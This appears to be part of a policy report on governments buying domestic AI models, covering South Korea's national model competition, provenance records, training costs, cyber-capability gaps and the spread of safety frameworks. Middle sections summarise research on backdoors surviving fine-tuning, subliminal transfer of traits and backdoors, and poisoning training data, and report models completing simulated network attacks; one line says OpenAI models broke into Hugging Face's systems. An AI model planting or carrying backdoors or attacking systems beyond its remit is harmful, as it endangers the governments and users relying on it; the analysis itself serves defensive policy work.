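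In August the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had the highest score of the four on an international benchmark index. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, quotes Ryu as saying that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability. Kan and colleagues found the decision baffling. They heard that reviewers had also worried that foreign investors might move Motif's technology abroad, and they thought this concern odd because the rules required every team to publish its work. If they heard correctly, the reviewers considered who owned the company as well as how it made its model. Motif filed an objection, and the ministry defended its scoring, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

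LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing, and Park (2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that the ministry will choose the final two in early 2027. Naver Cloud is not among them, but in September the ministry picked a group led by the company to build a national model for cybersecurity, as reported in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

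### What the Korean test leaves out

A model can start from fresh weights and still learn a great deal from foreign models. Upstage trained Solar Open on about 19.7 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Because good Korean text is scarce, it generated nearly a quarter of them (4.5 trillion) with its own earlier model and other open models. In one late phase of pre-training, synthetic text made up 64% of the data.

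Upstage also collected answers from GLM-4.5-Air and a Qwen model to help it judge which questions were difficult, and used those judgements to choose training examples. So the Chinese model that Ko accused Upstage of copying did have some influence on Solar Open, which comparing weights would not reveal. Upstage disclosed this in its report, and the practice didn't break the ministry's condition, which was about weights.

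### Building openly on foreign weights

Singapore chose the approach that South Korea ruled out, building on foreign models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, but built later ones on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Starting from a model that can already write and reason saves a small team a lot of computing power. AI Singapore discloses the base model in names such as Qwen-SEA-LION. A buyer knows that the languages and later training reflect local priorities, and that the model could have inherited something from its base.

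Experiments suggest that fine-tuning does not reliably remove an inherited backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models that already had a backdoor on up to 5,000 clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in one test environment and every time in another. The researchers had planted it heavily, though, and a national developer may use far more data. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that a developer's ordinary training left one backdoor working only about a fifth of the time, but that a saboteur who planned for this training could make the backdoor much more durable.

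Ryu said that future rounds in South Korea might score teams by how much of the training they had done themselves. That would reward skill fairly, but these results suggest that a foreign encoder a team has lightly retrained could be nearly as risky as one it has left unchanged.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A developer that trains its model on insecure code written by another model may teach it to write insecure code too. A less obvious risk is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the text appears unrelated to that trait.

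*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and sometimes the student began to favour cats too. Someone checking the data for mentions of cats would have found only numbers.

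Later work has partly explained this. In its review of earlier research, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the transfer depends on the few places where teachers with different traits would have produced different text, and that hiding those places from the student mostly prevents it. The review also mentions that backdoors can pass between models this way, so the effect matters to a government.

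Cloud and colleagues found that hidden signals passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. If that holds generally, hidden signals in foreign text pose little risk to a model trained from fresh weights, while a model built on Qwen would be exposed to signals in text that another Qwen model wrote. South Korea's rule would then have a security benefit.

The evidence conflicts on whether preferences can pass between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not pass in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, which have about 7 billion parameters each. The largest rise was for dogs, from 11.9% of answers to 13.2%, and in several cases the preference fell. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences for animals, trees and colours did pass between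 models with different starting weights, training data and designs.

The models in the second study had only about 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The study also pooled six traits and compared each student with a matched control, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The two results may therefore be compatible, since some transfer between unrelated models could exist but be too weak to notice in a larger model's behaviour.

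Both studies tested harmless preferences, and neither comes close to showing that a spy could sabotage a ministry's model this way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect apparently brittle and leaves tests on leading closed models to future work. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. For now, a buyer has more reason to worry about inherited weights and plainly bad synthetic data.

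### What Apertus discloses

The Swiss model Apertus is easier to check than Solar Open or SEA-LION. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the weights, the training code, the means to reconstruct the training data, and intermediate checkpoints.

Apertus isn't purely Swiss, because its developers trained it on Nvidia chips and used web text in more than 1,000 languages. But an outsider who suspects that some phrase is a trigger can search the training data for it. An outsider with enough computing power can also start from one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. A SEA-LION buyer can't do either for the base model's original training, because Meta, Google and Alibaba haven't published their data.

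Such openness also lets a saboteur see which websites the developers used and try to plant text there before they collect data for the next version. Commercial developers that won't publish their records could show them to a government examiner in confidence, as the Korean teams did with their training logs.

### What a label can certify, and what a record should contain

A buyer can learn from a domestic-origin label which company is legally responsible for a model and which government can inspect that company. If an examiner has checked the training records, the label can also certify that the developer started from fresh weights. It can't certify that the training data was clean or that nobody on the staff tampered with the model, and the developer may still depend on foreign chips.

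A provenance record would be more useful than a label if it covered:

- the base model and any other pre-trained parts, with their exact versions and licences
- the sources of the training data, and a digital fingerprint of the data as the developer used it
- every other model that wrote, ranked or filtered training data
- the training code, logs and checkpoints
- the people and companies who could change any of these, including the cloud operator
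- a fingerprint of the final weights, to match the record to the model in use, and a list of later changes

Developers write these records themselves, so an examiner has to be able to catch false ones. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints and an examiner repeats ten randomly chosen stretches of training, using about 1% of the original compute. If the developer had lied about the data in 200 stretches, the examiner would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them. If it had lied about only one, the chance would be 1%. Repeated training also rarely gives the same weights, so the examiner could miss a small discrepancy. And if the data was already poisoned when an honest developer collected it, repeating the training would reproduce the backdoor.

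Records are most useful after somebody finds a problem. If researchers discovered a backdoor in one version of Qwen, a government with good records could find every system built on that version within hours. A government that had recorded only its suppliers' nationality would have to ask each supplier, and some might not know.

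## Whether national suppliers can keep up

A developer with perfect records can still produce a poor model, have weak security, or employ too few specialists to find a dangerous fault before release. If national suppliers are worse than foreign ones in any of these ways, a government that prefers them loses some assurance. The models that national suppliers train from scratch are far less capable than those of the leading American and Chinese developers, and catching up costs more every year. Security and testing depend less on the developer's size, because a government can pay for much of both itself.

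### What a government loses when its supplier falls behind

A weak model does the most harm when a government uses it to defend its networks. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for flaws, found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers had known about. Developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare a country without models this capable to an under-resourced organisation with ageing systems, where only the attackers benefit from AI. But a ministry can fix basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords without a frontier model, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit failings of this kind.

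A supplier with poor security is easier to break into, and an intruder who reaches its training systems could plant a backdoor. If the whole government buys from that supplier, the backdoor could reach every ministry. If the supplier also has few people testing its models, a fault might stay in place until an attacker finds it.

### The price of staying close to the frontier

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Chips and staff are the largest expenses, and both are scarce. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that includes several of the same researchers, reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models is growing by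 a factor of five a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year, so the largest training runs are probably taking a growing share of the supply.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, the budget for India's whole AI mission would cover less than two weeks of Anthropic's spending, and the $350 million for South Korea's competition would cover about three days. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic's spending also covers running its models for customers.

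Computing power is also concentrated. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, is the source of Woodward and Rogoyski's figure that the United States and China hold 90% of it. Every other country has to share the remaining tenth or rent from abroad.

Followers have one large advantage, which is that any given level of ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Suppose a national supplier has a tenth of a leading developer's training budget. For each year it is willing to be behind, the bill falls by a factor of 2.4, because the leader was spending less then, and by another factor of 3, because techniques have improved since. It can therefore afford a model as good as the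 leader's from about 1.17 years, or 14 months, earlier:

10 ÷ (2.4 × 3)^1.17 ≈ 1

To stay 14 months behind, the supplier has to multiply its budget by 2.4 every year, which means spending about 33 times as much after four years. If its budget stays flat, it falls about five months further behind each year. IBM stopped manufacturing chips under similar pressure.

This is a rough calculation. The 2.4 figure comes from 2024 and covers final training runs, so it leaves out failed experiments. A follower also can't use techniques that the leaders keep secret, which would widen its gap. But it can skip most of the training by starting from someone else's open-weight model.

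### Where the national money goes

CNAS's index of government-backed AI projects outside the US and China listed 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU by June 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About 59% concern infrastructure such as data centres, 32% models and 9% data, with some projects counted twice.

Investment is concentrated in far fewer countries than the projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for roughly 90%. Outside that group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures may overstate spending, because CNAS had to combine announced plans with money that governments have already spent.

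More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after CNAS first published the index in April, though some of those projects may have undisclosed ones.

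Abu Dhabi's government, for example, sponsors a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" that keeps sensitive data inside the emirate. Oracle provides and runs the cloud, Nvidia supplies more than 4,000 chips, and Deloitte helps set it up. This arrangement protects the data from some risks, but the US government has legal power over all three American firms.

National models are also often built on American ones. The base model is known for 25 of about 63 model projects, and 14 of those use Meta's Llama. Another 21 projects had trained models from scratch by June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS says that all of the from-scratch models "lag far behind the frontier" and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the larger ones, has 519 billion parameters and took about 73 days to train on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips.

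Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, but the size of these projects makes it doubtful that a protected supplier can build its own frontier model. Its more immediate competitor is the best open-weight model, which its government could download without paying for training.

### How far behind Kimi K3 was in July

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how far Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, trailed the best closed models at hacking. The same skills help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, a week before the tests.

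*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into a working attack. The model gets credit for each stage it completes. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

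| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Vulnerabilities taken to the final stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the network attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

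The testers called these results preliminary. They turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and its overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had a planted attack route, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

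The samples were also small. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The result on code execution is firmer. K3 failed all 41 tasks, which would happen about one time in twenty if its true success rate were 7%, but the result rules out a rate anywhere near the American models' 49%.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain K3's weakness. If so, national suppliers that distill the leaders' models may have the most trouble copying skills those models refuse to demonstrate, including some that defenders want.

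### Newer models since July

The July results were soon out of date. In October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 but much more training after the first stage. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for K3. A version trained on hacking material that Moonshot had removed from the public model solved 90.5%. Moonshot said it removed the material to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. A government that downloads the public model for defence therefore gets a slightly weaker version.

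AISI then ran its own tests, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. By then, the closed models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on a network with stronger security and no planted route.

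Estimates of the gap in time are fairly close to one another:

| Who measured it | What they compared | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

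The first row comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the second from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The others come from Epoch AI and from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A government that can use Chinese open-weight models is therefore about three to seven months behind the best public models. A government that excludes them and relies on Ergo is nearly twice as far behind on Raschka's measure.

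A few months can matter more at some times than at others. AISI warned in July that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made that spring. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open models could repeat it within about half a year.

### Security and testing on a small budget

Some security and testing costs are the same for developers of any size. Suppose a competent security and testing team has 100 specialists and costs $30 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current annual spending on computing, but more than 8% of the whole budget for South Korea's competition. A small supplier would therefore be tempted to hire ten people instead.

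Many national developers publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them. SK Telecom, for example, released the weights of A.X K1 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. A spy would gain more by altering such a model before publication than by stealing it. The company therefore still has to protect its training data, its code and the accounts of everyone who can change them, and vetting staff matters as much as it would for a closed model.

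It is hard to compare how well suppliers protect their systems, vet their staff and test for dangerous abilities, because CNAS's entries have no standard heading for these practices. The entries do give each project's budget, licence, technical details and partners. The entry for A.X K1 also names a public agency as the national benchmark evaluator, a form of outside testing that measures ability rather than safety.

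Outsiders have published more about the security of some leading models. AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with their safeguards off, which only the developers could arrange. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called that Chinese model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". A buyer can learn little from these tests about who could have tampered with a model at the developer's offices, and a published safety framework doesn't settle that either. A government can ask its national supplier for much better evidence, but it has to put the request in the contract.

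### Options between building and renting

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe several options between funding a frontier developer and renting a foreign model over the internet, and advise governments to use different ones for different work.

| Option | Main costs | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model on domestic machines | Hardware, electricity and staff | Hidden behaviour in the weights, and no promise of a next version |
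| License a company's model and run it at home | The licence fee as well as the hardware and staff | The owner may refuse to license newer versions |
| Set up a public evaluation body | Specialists, and new tests as models improve | Developers of closed models may not cooperate |
| Use several suppliers | Connecting, testing and maintaining each model | One government may control them all |
| Pool money and staff with allies | A share of a large budget, and some loss of control | Partners may disagree or leave |

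Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. If K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, or ten of the 140-gigabyte chips that SK Telecom used. Training A.X K1, a much smaller model, took more than 100 times as many chips. A real service would need more than ten, to provide working memory, spare capacity and enough computing power for large numbers of users. Moonshot's licence lets other organisations run K3 on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

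A government that hosts an open-weight model still depends on the developer for new versions, which could stop coming. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China might restrict future releases, for example if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

Lu and colleagues point out that licensing a model can cost less than paying for each request if officials use it heavily, but more if they don't. A licence may suit a country that wants a closed model but can't risk suddenly losing access, provided a developer agrees to supply a copy.

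The computing is cheap for an evaluation body. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Most of the expense probably goes on paying experts to build the networks, especially since the best models soon solve them. AISI and CAISI published their results on K3 within a week of its launch and before the weights were due to be released, so a well-prepared body can keep up with new releases. Such a body could also test a national supplier's models, which would partly make up for the supplier's lack of staff.

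A government that uses several suppliers has to test every extra model, so a small ministry might do better to test two models well than five badly. Lu and colleagues also want governments to diversify their chips, experts and energy sources.

Allies have begun to pool resources on a modest scale. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to provide AI for public administration, hosted in European data centres and overseen by a board of European nationals. Reaching the frontier together would take far more money. If ten countries each contributed as much as South Korea spent on its competition, they would have $3.5 billion, which is about a month of Anthropic's computing costs. The same sum would pay for the hypothetical $30 million security and testing team for more than a century. Unless the allies are prepared to spend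 on the scale of Leicht's $500 billion project, their pooled money would therefore achieve much more in testing and security than in training.

Some allies might decide to build their own frontier AI anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The US could deny other countries its GPS service in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US. Unlike Galileo's satellites, however, frontier models get 2.4 times as expensive every year.

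### When an older model is good enough

Much government work doesn't need the best model. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which performs below the frontier, to translate confidential documents. It does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS. Once the translations are accurate enough, the canton loses little by not having the newest model. Singapore's skills agency, SkillsFuture, uses a purchased model with its private database to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. Lu and colleagues say the agency processes its data 62.5 times faster this way.

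Defence is different because attackers improve too. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no working safeguards. A country that has only open-weight models, or a weaker national one, gets no such head start because its tools are no better than the attackers'.

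A ministry that buys a domestic model may still cope with attacks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can hold off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. One successful defence by a company full of AI engineers doesn't settle the argument, since most ministries are closer to the hospital in how quickly they can adapt.

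A protected supplier could therefore serve a translation office or a benefits agency well for years. A cyber defence team has more reason to want the best foreign model while it is available, and to have a tested open-weight model already running on its own machines in case it loses access.

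## How frontier safety practices spread and what national purchasing does to them

A supplier whose models are less capable than the leaders' could still copy the leaders' safety practices, many of which cost far less than training a model. Most national suppliers have not publicly done so, and their governments have rarely asked them to. The practices that have spread most widely did so through public pledges, laws in large markets and contact between specialists. A preference for domestic models could help or hinder all three, but there is little evidence yet that it has done either.

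### How a practice becomes expected

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm spreads between states in three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough do, the norm reaches a tipping point and other governments follow quickly, often because they care how the rest of the world sees them. Eventually people take the norm for granted. Campaigners for women's suffrage took more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over 20 states, but about 48 more followed in the next 20 years.

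Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm, and that some states are critical, meaning the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Countries that made landmines, for example, were critical to banning them. For frontier safety practices, the critical states are the US and China, because their companies make nearly all of the most capable models. If a dozen governments required these practices only of their national suppliers, the practices might look widespread without covering the most dangerous models.

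Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, describe four ways policies spread between governments: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Practices can spread between companies in much the same ways, and a national preference for domestic models could affect all four.

Coercion means that a powerful actor makes others worse off if they refuse. A government does this when it makes safety tests a condition of a contract or of selling in its market. A national preference therefore gives the government more power over its domestic supplier and less over foreign developers that it won't buy from.

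Competition spreads a practice when firms or countries adopt it to avoid losing business to their rivals. Simmons and colleagues describe research showing that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors for trade and investment had done so. Developers might likewise publish safety tests if customers favoured developers that did, or drop a precaution because their rivals had dropped it. A developer with a guaranteed customer faces less pressure to do either. A national preference could therefore make it easier for developers to keep an expensive precaution, but also to ignore a useful one.

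Learning depends on evidence that a practice works. More national developers would produce more experience to learn from, but a government may not disclose the problems it finds if the model is used for defence work. Governments can also learn selectively. Simmons and colleagues describe a study which found that rich countries deciding whether to shrink their public sectors acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

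Emulation means copying a practice without needing evidence that it works. Governments copy countries they admire or identify with, or follow experts whose advice has become standard. A small supplier might publish a safety framework because serious developers do, and a government that wants the world to take its supplier seriously might encourage this. National pride could have the opposite effect if officials see the practice as foreign. Imitators may also commit to a practice and do little to carry it out. For example, many developing countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to more welfare spending only in developed countries.

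### Promises made in Seoul

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and a developer first tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea helped turn the idea into an international promise by persuading 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks. The UK government announced that they would also be open about their approach to safety and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

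More companies had joined the commitments by February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Twelve of the 20 had published frameworks for severe risks by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats these twelve frameworks as the main body of such policies. Based on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the 11 American signatories had published one, but only three of the nine from other countries had.

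The table shows where national suppliers and leading Chinese developers stood. Information on the Seoul commitments and on frameworks comes from METR's December 2025 list and, for Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* (2026), with information up to June 2026. Signatures to the EU's code of practice come from the European Commission's September 2026 list. The last column covers only the four companies that FLI graded.

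| Supplier | Signed at Seoul | Published a safety framework | Signed the EU code | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Yes | No | Yes | No public mention |
| Cohere (Canada) | Yes | Yes, 2025 | Yes | Not graded |
| Naver (South Korea) | Yes | Yes, 2024 | No | Not graded |
| LG AI Research (South Korea) | No | None listed | No | Not graded |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | No | None listed | No | Not graded |
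| Upstage (South Korea) | No | None listed | No | Not graded |
| TII (United Arab Emirates) | Yes | No | No | Not graded |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Yes | Yes, 2025 | No | Not graded |
| Sarvam AI (India) | No | None listed | No | Not graded |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (China) | Yes | No | No | None commissioned |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | No public mention |
| Alibaba (China) | No | No | No | No public mention |
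| Moonshot AI (China) | No | None listed | No | Not graded |

Signing a commitment did not reliably show what a company would do. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, but by June 2026 it had not published the framework it had promised, and FLI's panel of seven experts gave it the lowest score of nine companies. The panel relied mostly on public evidence and Mistral did not answer FLI's survey, so the company may do more than outsiders can see. FLI also campaigns for stricter control of AI. But outsiders don't need the panel's scores to check whether Mistral has published its framework.

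Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee good practice either. xAI, an American company, had published one and still got a failing grade. FLI found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

Outside testing is harder to fake because someone besides the developer knows what was tested, but some developers were slow to allow it. At the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Two years later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told FLI that the longest they had given outside testers continuous access was between two and three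 weeks. Z.ai told FLI that nobody had done such testing on its model.

Outsiders can still test many of these suppliers' models after release, as the American and British institutes have done with several Chinese ones, but by then it may be too late to withdraw a dangerous model.

### Laws that apply to foreign developers

The EU's AI Act puts the most obvious pressure on foreign developers, because it applies to anyone who sells in Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer's duties under the Act depend on how much computing was used to train the model. Developers have to meet transparency and copyright rules for models above 10^23 operations, and also have to assess and reduce serious risks for those above 10^25.

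The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that developers must always manage: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. If Mistral follows the code, which it has signed, the AI Office can therefore learn things about the company that the public can't.

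A company that signs the code does not have to prove its compliance some other way, because the European Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The 21 full signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include many foreign developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The complaint suggests that US officials thought the pressure was working.

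Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI then published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, according to FLI. EU law doesn't account for all of this change, because American states had also passed laws. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours.

Leicht doubts that the EU's influence will last. He argues that a law changes foreign companies' behaviour most easily when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can settle the details quietly and companies build their procedures around them. AI is now too prominent for that. He also questions how much the EU's transparency rules add to California's. Franklin (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view and wants middle powers to replace voluntary commitments with mandatory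 rules for every model in their territory, so that developers adopt them to keep access to the market. The list of signatories supports Franklin on whether developers will sign, but it doesn't show what happens when a rule becomes expensive to follow, which is Leicht's concern.

A preference for European models in public purchasing would not remove much of this pressure, because the AI Act also covers sales to companies and consumers. Suppose public bodies make up 15% of an American developer's European sales. If they all switched to Mistral, the developer would still put the other 85% at risk by ignoring the Act. Europe would lose more influence if governments also pushed banks, hospitals and power companies to buy European models.

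A preference can also move government work to models that the strictest rules don't cover. SK Telecom's A.X K1 is an example. If each of its 1,536 training chips could do about 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed for 73 days, the total was:

1,536 × 73 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^24

That is less than half of the EU's threshold for safety duties, even though A.X K1 is one of the larger national models. Exempting smaller models is reasonable if the duties are meant for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, since weaker models are less likely to do so. But a ministry that switched from a leading American model to a small domestic one would be relying on a developer with fewer legal duties to test its model.

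South Korea's law has a higher threshold. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks over a model's lifetime and set up a system for managing safety incidents. These duties begin at 10^26 operations, about 25 times the estimate for A.X K1. The act also applies to foreign companies whose services affect South Korean users, and large ones without an office there must appoint a local representative. So the law is more likely to require frontier safety practices of OpenAI than of the companies competing to build South Korea's national model.

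### Chinese versions of the same practices

American agencies buy little from Chinese developers, but some of the same safety ideas have spread to China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with danger thresholds like those in American frameworks.

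This looks more like learning or imitation than foreign pressure, though Chinese specialists may also have reached similar conclusions on their own. Franklin sees signs that China is willing to talk, including a national AI safety association launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. Franklin also thinks the rift between Europe and the US makes such talks easier. Neither side has to buy the other's models for this kind of exchange to happen.

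Chinese law has concentrated on unlawful content. Rules from 2023 require providers to remove any that their models generate, correct the models and report the matter to the authorities. FLI points out that this reporting system is designed to control information, not to prevent catastrophes. Its reviewers thought that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba owed much of their safety rating to Chinese regulation, and urged them to do more than wait for the government's instructions. If the reviewers are right, Chinese developers will adopt further safety practices mainly when Beijing requires them, and a foreign buyer's contract will have little influence.

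### What governments ask for when they buy

Governments could use contracts to require frontier safety practices of suppliers that the law doesn't cover. No published purchasing rule or tender appears to make dangerous-capability tests, a safety framework or outside evaluation a condition of sale. Contracts for classified work may contain such terms, but most of these contracts are secret. The American GSA clause requires sellers to report weaker guardrails, but not to have a safety framework.

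Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, public bodies that want to use AI in sensitive areas such as health care or hiring have to give priority to products that have been assessed for their effects on people's basic rights. A foreign product can qualify as easily as a domestic one. The assessment doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control, but the government could use the same method for those.

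The ministry had an obvious opportunity to encourage safety frameworks through its competition to build a national model, but it did not require companies to publish one. Naver, a strong competitor, was the only one of the five original teams on METR's list of companies with a published safety framework. The ministry eliminated Naver under its rule about origin because the company had used a Chinese vision encoder. The three remaining companies were not on the list.

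A small supplier could start from METR's example framework for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. It could promise to run a few inexpensive tests and to add stronger safeguards only if the results became worrying. A ministry could ask for that in a contract without making the supplier hire many specialists.

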